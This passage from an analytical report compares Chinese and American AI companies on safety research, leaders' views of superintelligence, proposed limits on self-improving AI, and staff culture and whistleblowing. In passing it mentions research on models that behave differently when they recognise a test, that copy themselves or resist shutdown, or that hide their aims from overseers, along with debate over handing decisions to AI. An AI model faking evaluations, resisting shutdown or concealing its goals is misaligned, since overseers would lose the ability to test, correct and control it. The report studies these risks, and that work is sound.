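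Many of the Chinese papers study the same problems as Western ones. *Evaluation Faking*, from 2025, examines whether models behave differently when they recognise a test, and *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*, from 2024, examines whether models can copy themselves. Both papers concern loss of control, which Graylin found largely absent from the priorities of Chinese companies. A monthly total counts minor and major papers equally, so it can't show whether quality has risen as fast as volume.

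Much of this work takes place in universities. In July 2026, Tsinghua University in Beijing launched an AI safety hub that plans to send students abroad and host foreign researchers. Its speakers named Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI, two shared workplaces for safety researchers, as models.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory is the most prominent state-backed centre. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* notes that safety is not the laboratory's stated focus and that it mainly supports the Chinese AI industry. Even so, the laboratory built OpenCompass, a widely used model-testing platform, and SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark. According to AI Frontiers, the laboratory and Concordia AI also published their own tests of frontier models in 2025.

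Beijing has several other centres. CAICT tests models for the government, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also evaluates them. Yi Zeng, a reviewer for the AI Safety Index, is the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. By the end of 2024, Concordia AI had recorded more than 40 Chinese safety evaluations, and at least three government-backed institutes had published tests for frontier risks.

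The China AI Safety and Development Association links many of these institutions. It describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, but Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, found that its main job was to represent China abroad. As of June 2025 it did not test models itself, although several of its members did, so counting it as an additional laboratory would count the same researchers twice.

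### The American nonprofits

The United States has a network of independent nonprofits with no close equivalent in China. Besides METR, it includes Redwood Research, which studies how to control models that might be working against their users, and Palisade Research, which investigates behaviour such as resisting shutdown. Labenz argues that in the United States a few people with an unpopular idea can pursue it for a decade with money from one wealthy donor. A Chinese researcher with the same idea would usually need a university post and a conventional academic career.

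This independence has limits. A nonprofit that relies on one donor has to keep that donor interested, and one that tests unreleased models needs the developer's permission. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also help train the field's junior researchers by mentoring them through MATS, an AI safety research programme.

State-backed institutes have easier access to regulators but may be reluctant to criticise companies by name. CAICT found high risks in Chinese models in its 2025 assessments but kept most of the results anonymous, according to ChinAI. Customers therefore might not learn which models to avoid. However, Concordia AI, which is also based in Beijing, publishes safety scores for named models.

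### Does outside research change what companies release?

DeepSeek offers the best evidence that research done outside a Chinese AI company can shape its safety practice. Its red lines come from Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, so outside researchers helped define which risks should stop a release. There is no public case yet of DeepSeek withholding a model's weights because of them.

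Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory and chairs a national standards group on AI safety, which gives the laboratory a more direct route into national rules than an American nonprofit has. At the group's first meeting in March 2026, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. If the group turns the laboratory's tests into standards and regulators enforce them, even companies that have never published a safety paper could have to meet them.

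However, the growth in Chinese research has so far had little visible effect on what companies disclose, judging by how few safety results SemiAnalysis found. Companies may be using the research privately, but the papers alone are not evidence that they are.

Some findings would be especially useful to companies that publish weights. At an event around the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Chinese researchers presented a way to confine dangerous abilities to particular "experts", the specialised parts of some large models, so that a developer could remove those parts before release. Anthropic, which might use such a method itself, worked on a similar idea with AE Studio, an American company.

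In the United States, outside testers can examine some models before release, but the companies keep considerable control over what is published. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its testers need approval to publish findings from pre-release testing, and that it has the final say over what goes into its system cards. METR published its own report and said OpenAI's redactions had not changed its conclusions. OpenAI also said external tests took place after the model was in broad use inside the company, which was too late to prevent any harm from that use.

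On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes rules for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication, as well as discussions with employees. Anthropic also plans to host embedded evaluators, according to Mowshowitz. Embedded evaluators should be able to see evidence that a published paper or system card leaves out, but the companies will still decide whether to release the model.

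## What company leaders say about superintelligence

The leaders of nine of these companies say they are building AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. They disagree more about when it will arrive and whether it could end in catastrophe. Most of the five American leaders have given dates, and four of the five have warned of disaster. The Chinese leaders seldom do either, although Tang Jie of Z.ai has warned about losing human oversight.

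Aiming to build superintelligence, expecting it soon and fearing it are easily confused. A leader can spend billions on it without expecting it this decade, or expect it next year and look forward to it. Many leaders also talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people can, and don't always say whether they intend to go further.

| Company and leader | Aiming at superintelligence | Expecting it soon | Treating it as a source of catastrophe |
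|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Liang Wenfeng | AGI, then models that build their successors | No date | Not in Liang's leaked remarks; the company's policy lists loss of control |
| Alibaba, Eddie Wu | Yes, by name | No date | No, openly optimistic |
| Z.ai, Tang Jie | AGI, including models that train themselves | No date, but a two-year research push | Partly: warns about human oversight |
| Moonshot, Yang Zhilin | AGI and beyond | Too little evidence | Too little evidence |
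| Anthropic, Dario Amodei | Yes, usually as "powerful AI" | Yes, possibly by 2027 or 2028 | Yes |
| OpenAI, Sam Altman | Yes, by name | Yes, with an automated AI researcher planned for 2028 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis | AGI first | Even odds of AGI by 2030 | Yes |
| Meta, Mark Zuckerberg | Yes, by name | Yes, "in sight" | Very little |
| xAI, Elon Musk | Yes | Yes, in 2026 or 2027 | Yes |

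### What the Chinese leaders say

Liang Wenfeng rarely speaks in public, so the best evidence of his views is a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors on 20 May 2026. *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that institutions that invested in DeepSeek confirmed the transcript was genuine. *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”* (Huxiu, 2026), which published the long version, warns that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it, and that the text came from speech recognition and AI editing that did not separate the speakers. The outline is therefore more reliable than the exact words.

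DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng described progress as a staircase. Last year's step was reasoning in stages, and this year's is agents. The next is continual learning, where a model keeps learning after its training. Liang expects a "singularity" after that, when a model can do everything people can and develops its own next version, followed by robots as the last step. When an investor asked when continual learning would arrive, Liang gave no date and said the whole world was working on it. Liang also put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the United States, according to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026).

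Liang uses the word "restraint" repeatedly in the transcript, as the South China Morning Post reported in Feng (2026), *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak*. He meant taking a modest profit and not chasing users, rather than being cautious about AI, and argued that this makes DeepSeek more likely to reach AGI. None of the ten themes that 李 and 温 drew from the talk concerns catastrophe or loss of control. But investors had come to hear about the business, so we can infer little from this omission about what Liang thinks privately.

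Liang also promised investors in May that DeepSeek's strongest models would be open, because he saw no benefit in closing them. DeepSeek's December policy significantly qualifies that promise by making the release of their weights conditional on a safety margin.

Of the Chinese company leaders, Eddie Wu of Alibaba speaks most explicitly about superintelligence. Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025 Wu called AGI the company's "primary objective". That September, in a speech translated in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, Wu called AGI inevitable and only a beginning. Wu said AI would first learn from people, then act on their behalf (the current stage), and finally improve itself until it surpassed them. Wu expected the result to help with medicine, clean energy and interstellar travel. The speech ends with a passage on how people will live alongside superintelligence, in which Wu doesn't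 mention danger and says only that Alibaba is optimistic.

A year later Wu forecast that machines would do 99.9% of cognitive work, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold*. The figure comes from a round number: Wu imagined machine thinking growing to 1,000 times human thinking, and 1,000 parts out of 1,001 is 99.9%. Wu estimated the machine share today at under 3%, so machine thinking would have to grow more than 30,000-fold relative to human thinking. Wu gave no date, and the forecast is about the total volume of thinking, so it doesn't require any single system to be smarter than a person.

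Tang Jie has said more about risk. In a letter to Z.ai's staff on 11 July 2026, Tang named four goals on the way to AGI: long tasks, autonomous systems of agents, models that train themselves, and "extreme" safety governance. According to 每经网's *智谱创始人唐杰发布内部信* (2026), Z.ai planned to put resources on the scale of ten billion into interpretability research, but the article gave no currency. 字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026) explained the safety goal as limiting AI that is on its way to surpassing human intelligence.

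That would be a very large sum. Two days before the letter, Z.ai had raised HK$31.4 billion by selling new shares, to be spent by the end of 2027. If "ten billion" means Hong Kong dollars or yuan, Z.ai would be spending about a third of that money on interpretability alone. Yet by Z.ai's own account earlier that year, its Safety Center did no work on interpretability. The letter is best treated as a statement of intent until Z.ai hires the researchers or publishes their results.

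In July, Tang argued that security comes from openness, not barriers, according to *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026). This is defensible for cyber defence, where many people can look for flaws. It is harder to apply to a model that resists control, because nobody can recall the released copies.

At the AGI-Next conference in Beijing in January 2026, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot relayed an answer from the company's model, Kimi, about whether to keep developing AI that might threaten people. Kimi's answer was to continue, because giving up would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation. Yang evidently knows the argument about catastrophe, but one anecdote at the end of a talk is too little evidence to judge how seriously Moonshot takes it.

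Political limits on speech are probably only part of the reason Chinese company leaders say little about superintelligence. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* notes that prominent people in China avoid contradicting the Communist Party but have a good deal of freedom where it has not settled on a view. Loss of control over AI is not a forbidden subject, since Beijing's account of Xi Jinping's November 2026 talks with Donald Trump called for keeping AI under human control. Several Chinese scientists have discussed it for years, mostly in Chinese and to domestic audiences, so they were not simply trying to reassure foreigners.

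### What the American leaders say

Dario Amodei has written the most about both the promise and the danger of superintelligence. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI, meaning a system better than Nobel laureates in most fields, could be one to two years away, though it might take much longer. In September 2025, he had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%.

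Sam Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. His tone has since become more optimistic. *The Gentle Singularity*, his blog post from June 2025, calls OpenAI "a superintelligence research company" and says the takeoff has started. It still puts solving alignment before making superintelligence cheap and widely available. In October 2025 OpenAI set a goal of developing a true automated AI researcher by March 2028.

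Demis Hassabis is more cautious about dates. In January 2026 he gave even odds of AGI by the end of the decade. One of his tests is whether an AI that knew only what Einstein's contemporaries knew could work out general relativity. 字母榜 reported that in 2026 he said AI clearly could not do this yet and that something was missing. Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

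Mark Zuckerberg expects superintelligence soon but says very little about catastrophe. In a July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that developing it is "now in sight" and that Meta wants to give it to individuals to use for their own goals. He mentioned "novel safety concerns" and said Meta would be careful about what it releases openly. That September, he said that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate but that being late to superintelligence would be worse.

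Elon Musk gives the earliest dates for superintelligence and some of the highest odds of human annihilation. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he predicted that AI would be smarter than any person by the end of 2026 or 2027, and smarter than all of humanity combined around 2030. In February 2025, he had put the chance of annihilation at about 20%. His main proposal for avoiding it has been to build an AI that cares about finding the truth. This is a goal for the model's character and doesn't provide a way to check or contain the model.

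American leaders also have reasons to talk this way. Predicting short timelines helps them raise money, and warnings can make a product sound powerful. But Musk and Altman voiced their fears publicly before xAI and ChatGPT existed, so marketing can't be the whole explanation.

### Self-improving AI and the proposed speed limit

Leaders in both countries expect AI to help build better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Their reactions to it are better to compare than their general remarks, because the reactions are all about the same thing.

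Alibaba (2026) announced AI self-improvement as a success in September. Its model Qwen3.8-Max spent a month running 33 cycles of fully automated experiments on its own training, and its score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 40 to 45. The announcement does not describe how staff supervised the experiments. Tang Jie called self-improvement a critical path to AGI but also a source of new risks for human oversight (Li, 2026, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits*). Liang presented it to investors as one step in a longer progression.

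Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants to slow progress toward superintelligence. On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed that Congress write five principles into law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on self-improvement, and control over the pace of frontier development. Anthropic would start by waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and the wait could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026).

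To see what the wait would do, suppose Alder, the imaginary developer of Heron, uses each new model to build the next one. Building a model takes 180 days at first, then 60 and then 30 as the models get better at research.

| Time to build the next model | Added by a 14-day wait | Added by a 60-day wait | Added by a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 8% | 33% | 50% |
| 60 days | 23% | 100% | 150% |
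| 30 days | 47% | 200% | 300% |

A fixed wait has little effect while development is slow, but it matters more as development speeds up. A 90-day wait would limit Alder to about four generations a year, however fast its models worked, while a 14-day wait would allow up to 26. The actual delay could be smaller than these limits imply, because Alder's staff could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

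The wait is useful only if someone examines the new model during it. Two weeks might be enough to rerun standard tests, but probably not to discover that a model has learned to hide its aims. Anthropic's own limit is therefore a modest first step, and the stricter version depends on a law. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic.

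### Calls to slow down, with conditions

By July 2026, three American developers had said they could support slowing or pausing frontier AI development. Within days of each other, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said much the same about a pause. The Future of Life Institute found that all three made their support heavily conditional. Several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time, on identical terms that others could verify. No company offered to go first, and none defined what would trigger or end a pause, or who would judge.

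Such conditions are reasonable up to a point, since a company that stops alone may simply lose customers to a rival. But they also make the promise very easy to give, because all three companies, sincere or not, can carry on as before until somebody negotiates an agreement. An outsider could judge their sincerity by whether they lobby for the agreement and build the means of verifying it.

Amodei has gone further since September, when the first *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for a slowdown. It proposed that evaluators be embedded, that democratic governments and industry jointly control the pace, and that they coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic had also delayed training its next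 model.

Amodei still rejects a pause. In the November essay, Amodei calls stopping infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and Amodei believes AI can be built safely. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Export controls are hard to reconcile with the plan to coordinate, since China would be asked to slow down alongside a country that is trying to keep it behind. Arms control has worked between rivals before, but Chinese developers would have good reason to ask whether an agreement would make AI safer or just keep them behind.

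### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the debate shifted from how fast to build superintelligence to how much power it should have. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, publicly supported keeping people in charge, without naming Anthropic.

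Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that Anthropic's chief executive favoured surrendering human free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Amodei distinguished letting AI carry out a task, such as driving a car, from letting it govern society. Anthropic said it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

The beliefs of some employees are not company policy, and competitors had an obvious interest in the story. Still, Amodei's distinction is harder to maintain than the car example implies. A hospital that lets AI choose each patient's treatment hands over one task at a time, but its staff may eventually be unable to overrule the AI. Wu's forecast for Alibaba raises the same problem more sharply. Wu described the result as more free time, but people who do 0.1% of the thinking would struggle to check the rest.

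### Plans for staying in control

None of these companies has published a convincing plan for controlling AI much smarter than its makers. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute found no explicit strategy at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, although it credited their research. It found no public strategy at DeepSeek or Alibaba. Z.ai said it had an internal strategy, which outsiders can't assess. Reviewers found some constructive measures, including Anthropic's classifiers for blocking dangerous requests, Google DeepMind's promises to monitor its models and Meta's new provisions on loss of control, but judged them "entirely inadequate".

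DeepSeek's December policy, which came after that review, requires tests for loss of control before a release. That is a real improvement on saying nothing, but the policy covers only releases, and a self-improving model could be dangerous inside the company before anyone proposes to release it.

The best-known Chinese principle is the "45-degree line" of Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which holds that safety and capability should rise together. On a graph with capability along the bottom and safety up the side, equal progress makes a line at 45 degrees. If a company's new model gains 20 points in capability and only 5 in safety, the line rises at about 14 degrees, and under Zhou's principle the company should shift effort to safety until safety catches up.

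The principle is easy to remember and corrects a real imbalance, but it can't be used as a measurement yet because nobody has a common unit for safety and capability. If Alder scored safety out of 1,000 instead of 100, the same 5-point gain would become 50 points and the line would rise at 68 degrees, though the model would be no safer. Equal progress may also be too little, because a model that starts out less safe than it needs to be can follow the line perfectly and never reach the level of safety it needs.

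Zhou and colleagues set out a fuller roadmap in the paper that introduced the idea, grouping safety methods into three layers. The most basic layer brings a model roughly into line with human wishes, for instance by training it on good examples. The next lets people inspect the model and intervene, and the most advanced has the model reflect on its own values and the consequences of its actions. Logogram doubts some of the sorting and points out that several entries, such as supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, are research goals rather than working methods. The laboratory's later SafeWork-R1 model, which Zhou presents as safe by design, also seems to follow a fairly standard training process.

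Even so, the 45-degree line has had practical effects. The laboratory used it as the guiding principle for its 2025 tests of frontier models against red and yellow lines, and DeepSeek now draws on the red lines the laboratory wrote with Concordia AI. Amodei's speed limit is based on a similar idea, that safety work needs time to keep up. It is cruder than Zhou's principle, but a regulator could check whether a company had waited 14 days.

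### Does believing in superintelligence lead to safety work?

People sometimes explain the gap between American and Chinese safety work by saying that American leaders expect superintelligence and fear it, so they invest in preventing disaster. Anthropic's history fits this explanation well. Amodei writes that concern about AI's risks came years before the company, which set out to show that careful development was possible and so start a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take much more interest in that practice. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 staff to safety work in November.

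Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI publish most of the companies' safety research, and all three have leaders who have warned of human extinction. Meta and Alibaba, whose leaders want superintelligence but rarely mention catastrophe, publish far less. Leaders' fear of superintelligence therefore predicts a company's safety publishing better than their aim of building it, which predicts very little. But the first three companies also have long research traditions and plenty of money, and researchers who were already worried tend to choose them, so their leaders' fear may not explain all of the difference.

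xAI is the clearest exception. Musk has warned about AI for longer than most of the others, and in March 2023 signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on the most powerful models. Musk incorporated xAI the same month. Yet xAI shows little sign of safety research, and the Future of Life Institute saw no continuing engagement with existential risk there in 2026. China has a similar case outside the companies. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the same letter, but Logogram notes that the academy has not become a major producer of safety research.

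Fear of superintelligence can also lead people to race to build it. Someone who thinks it is both dangerous and close has a strong reason to make sure the right people build it first, and nearly everyone thinks they are the right people. Worry about AI has led to the founding of at least three frontier developers. Musk and Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly out of worry about Google, former OpenAI staff then founded Anthropic, and Musk founded xAI as an alternative to both. Amodei acknowledges the problem, writing that a race to the top works better for a company in the lead but that being ahead also speeds up the field.

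Amodei and Musk may differ more in how much they think a developer can reduce the risk from AI than in how much they fear it. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, and argues that careful choices can make the risk very small. That belief gives a company a reason to pay for safety research. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, Musk said AI would most likely turn out well, and that if it didn't, it would at least be interesting to be alive to see it. Two companies are far too few to establish this difference in belief as the cause, but it would explain why similar fears led to such different spending.

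A company can also start planning for loss of control without a founder who is known to fear it, as DeepSeek did. DeepSeek's policy draws on outside researchers' work and appeared a week after Concordia AI published its shutdown tests of a DeepSeek model.

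## What visitors, staff and former staff say about culture

Visitors who toured Chinese AI labs in 2026 met few engineers who wanted to talk about catastrophe. That year, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic argued about it in open letters, resignation posts and conversations with reporters. The contrast is hard to interpret because people keep quiet both when they aren't worried and when speaking up is risky.

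Suppose an engineer at Alder thinks Heron is too dangerous to launch. First-hand accounts can help answer several questions. Would colleagues find it normal to discuss this over lunch? Could the engineer object without damaging their career? Would the objection reach anyone with the power to delay the launch? If it didn't, and the engineer went to a newspaper, what would happen next?

### Nathan Labenz's two weeks in China

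Labenz, the podcast host who visited in July 2026, recounted on Cognitive Revolution asking a professor with many AI safety papers whether colleagues traded estimates of the chance of catastrophe, or "p(doom)", over lunch. The professor said no and asked, with some surprise, whether Americans did. The professor's circle also didn't read *AI 2027*, a well-known American scenario about a race to superintelligence, because it was "too political". One would expect people who study AI safety for a living to discuss catastrophe more than most. But they work at a university, so the anecdote is weak evidence about engineers at DeepSeek or Alibaba.

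Labenz also asked whether anyone was trying to give models a character rooted in Chinese philosophy, much as Anthropic uses a written constitution to shape Claude's values, and found nobody who was. The researchers he met preferred clear rules and models that follow them reliably. One professor explained that "we're all engineers". Labenz places OpenAI on the same side of the debate, so this preference reflects a technical view more than indifference.

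At one large technology company, Labenz met the general counsel and the heads of marketing, communications and AI security. They insisted that they cared about catastrophic risks, including biological and nuclear weapons. They also said that an AI agent follows the American safety debate and writes them a daily report. A company can easily tell a foreign podcaster that it cares, so the statement is weak evidence. The daily report is slightly better evidence because somebody had to set it up, but it might also be useful for communications work.

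Labenz's general impression was that established companies do more safety work than start-ups, which are racing to catch up. He thinks some start-ups reason that if an American model with the same abilities has been public for a year without causing a disaster, theirs probably won't either. The worry he heard everywhere was about agents.

Labenz chose, without being asked, to follow the Chatham House rule, which lets a listener repeat what people said but not identify them. This protects the people he met, but no one can check whether they were typical. Organisers who were wary of a podcaster also kept him out of some closed-door meetings between Chinese and foreign experts, where people may have been more candid. Anthropic sponsors the programme, though Labenz paid for his own travel and accepted only about six meals from his hosts. The sponsorship is a stronger reason for caution about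 his praise of Anthropic's safeguards than about his account of what a professor told him.

### What other visitors heard

Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher, visited Z.ai, Moonshot, Alibaba and several other developers that spring. He reports in *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, published by Interconnects, that far fewer researchers there than in the United States had views on AI's long-term social risks or wanted to influence them. Questions about how models should behave met with "simple confusion", and the researchers saw their job as building the best model. Many of the main contributors were still students, who are probably in a weak position to challenge a launch.

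Lambert first attributed this reticence to humility. On 7 May he corrected the post, writing that the researchers had grown up in a system that does not encourage debate about how society should change. This makes their silence harder to interpret, because people in such a system may hide their opinions or may never have had much reason to form any.

A reader who claimed to work at one of the labs replied that Lambert had missed the rivalry between them, perhaps because people didn't want to show it to a visitor. The reader also complained that a "pure engineering mindset", along with power, often drowned out broader thinking about society and morality. If that claim of employment is true, at least one employee objected to the attitude Lambert described, though in a comment on a foreign website.

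In Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, a researcher who trained agents said they took some of their safety cues from Western institutions such as METR. The visitors cautioned that they had met only a few people at each company.

A third account, on the blog Interconnected, estimates that its author's group spoke to researchers from roughly 85% of China's leading labs. Some conversations took place over pizza, and others in large conference rooms that made the guests look "like foreign dignitaries". The trip overlapped with Lambert's in dates and labs, so the two writers may have attended the same meetings.

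The South China Morning Post's *What a visit to China's AI labs reveals* (2026) describes visitors to a Shanghai AI institute asking why a wall-sized ink painting of the industry placed Huawei's chip at an estuary. A staff member reminded them more than once that the painting was art and not an official statement. A staff member this cautious about a painting is unlikely to tell foreign visitors about a worrying test result.

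### Chinese staff who speak in public

Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, writes kernels, the low-level code that makes chips run AI models quickly. On 13 September 2026 he published a blog post about living alongside AI with superhuman abilities. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) includes a partial translation. Liu expected AI to write kernels as well as he could within a year. He kept working on AI because he thought other companies would carry on regardless and end his career.

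Liu thought society might move towards communism or towards the world of the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, where a few technology companies control most resources. He cut short his description of the communist future because he worried about the censors. Five days later the post was still online, and several Chinese outlets, including the state-owned Yicai, had covered it sympathetically. DeepSeek had not supported Liu or asked him to take it down.

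So a DeepSeek employee can discuss the dangers of advanced AI in public, at least in some forms. But Liu was worried about jobs and concentrated power, and the targets of his criticism were American. He compared Anthropic permanently controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, and gave DeepSeek's open releases as his reason for staying. DeepSeek's culture would face a much harder test if an employee wrote that the company's next model was too dangerous to release.

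Zhang Chi, who worked at ByteDance's Seed unit from 2025 to 2026, has also spoken under his own name. On Into Asia's *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*, he described two-hour naps and the shortcuts Chinese labs take to catch up. He is now an assistant professor at Peking University, so talking about a former employer doesn't seem to have prevented an academic career. But describing working life is less sensitive than accusing a company of ignoring a danger.

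### Resignations and open letters in the United States

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He warned of unsafe development practices and said people were underestimating what AI could do (MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). He gave up his equity to leave (Mills, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said.

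According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Axios was still calling Hubinger the company's alignment lead in late November, so he apparently kept his job after publicly agreeing with a departing critic. That is a good sign for openness, but his reply is worrying for safety because he is the person best placed to know whether there is a plan.

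In July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. The statement had signatures from 1,134 employees on the day it appeared, and the count later reached 1,171. Signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Stan (2026) noted in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the statement and that it did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

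Staff at those two companies needed little courage to sign the letter, because their bosses signed it too. The letter is better evidence that staff there commonly talk about severe risk. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", and Micah Carroll, who works on misaligned models at the same company, worried that safety work might not keep up. Chinese engineers had no obvious reason to sign a request to the US government, so we could infer very little from their absence.

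### The staff dispute of November 2026

The disagreement sharpened in the autumn. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that the two companies had built models far more powerful than the ones they sold, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. The report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought their leaders no longer understood how serious the risks were.

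One proposal was for the companies to keep their strongest models internal. Anthropic's spokesperson answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that the company had delayed training a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. In these replies, neither company explained who inside it could stop a launch if the staff's fears proved justified.

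Two dozen people are a small fraction of the two companies' workforces, and some may not work at either. Employees who talk to reporters are also likely to be less happy than their colleagues. Opinion at Anthropic is divided, since Axios reported a day later that some employees there favoured handing decisions to superintelligent AI.

This dissent shows that staff care about severe risks but failed to settle the matter inside the company. People seldom take a complaint to a journalist if they think their managers are dealing with it. The Future of Life Institute therefore counts a lack of leaks as a good sign, provided the company is resolving concerns internally. But because neither leaks, outsiders can't easily tell such a company from one where everybody is afraid to speak.

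### Contracts and whistleblowing policies

The consequences of going public depend partly on what people have signed. OpenAI faced disputes over clauses that stopped former staff from criticising it and let it take back their shares. The disputes led to the "Right to Warn" campaign of June 2024, which called for stronger whistleblower protection. A month later, Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements.

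Meta still enforces a non-disparagement clause against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who wrote a critical memoir. An emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, and each breach could cost her $50,000. The case isn't about AI safety, but it could discourage AI researchers at Meta from voicing concerns publicly. A Google DeepMind engineer has told a British employment tribunal that the company dismissed him unfairly after he protested against its military AI work for Israel. Google disputes this.

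The institute scored each company's whistleblowing rules on 29 points, each from 0 to 10.

| Company | Overall | Ways to report | Protection from retaliation | Investigation | Rules on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Google | 5.6 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Meta | 4.7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alibaba | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
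| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The institute found no public whistleblowing policy at any of the three Chinese companies, though Alibaba tells staff in its code of ethics to report violations to a compliance officer and promises not to retaliate. A zero means only that the institute found no information, and Z.ai skipped these questions in the survey. Google has no public policy either, but it has a public code of conduct and described its internal rules in the survey. The Chinese companies might have internal rules too, so the gap between 0 and 5.6 probably exaggerates the difference. The American policies are also partly a response to California law, which requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report catastrophic risks.

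Even the best whistleblowing policies have gaps. Anthropic got full marks for protecting staff who report breaches of its safety framework, but zero for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives and zero for protecting people who go to the media after other routes fail. OpenAI has a channel for complaints about executives and promises to acknowledge reports within seven days, but it scored zero for letting anonymous reporters and investigators exchange messages. Every company scored zero for measuring how well its system works, so outsiders can't judge whether staff trust these channels.

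The institute's one Chinese case dates from 2021 and did not involve AI. An Alibaba employee publicly accused a manager and a client of sexual assault after the company ignored her internal complaints. Alibaba fired the manager, but three months later it fired the employee too, for "spreading false information". It also dismissed ten colleagues who had publicised the case. The institute found no disputes or leaks at DeepSeek or Z.ai, which could mean that staff are content, that they are afraid, or that no one outside the companies heard about any problems.

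### Fewer worries or higher costs?

The accounts of private conversations are consistent with Chinese staff worrying less. Lambert's hosts seemed puzzled by his questions, and people hiding an opinion would more likely have seemed guarded. Chinese engineers have also had less to be frightened by, because the alarm at OpenAI and Anthropic came from unreleased models stronger than anything on the market. Labenz put Chinese developers about nine months behind. If staff worry because of exposure to such models, Chinese engineers should become more vocal in the second half of 2027 or somewhat later.

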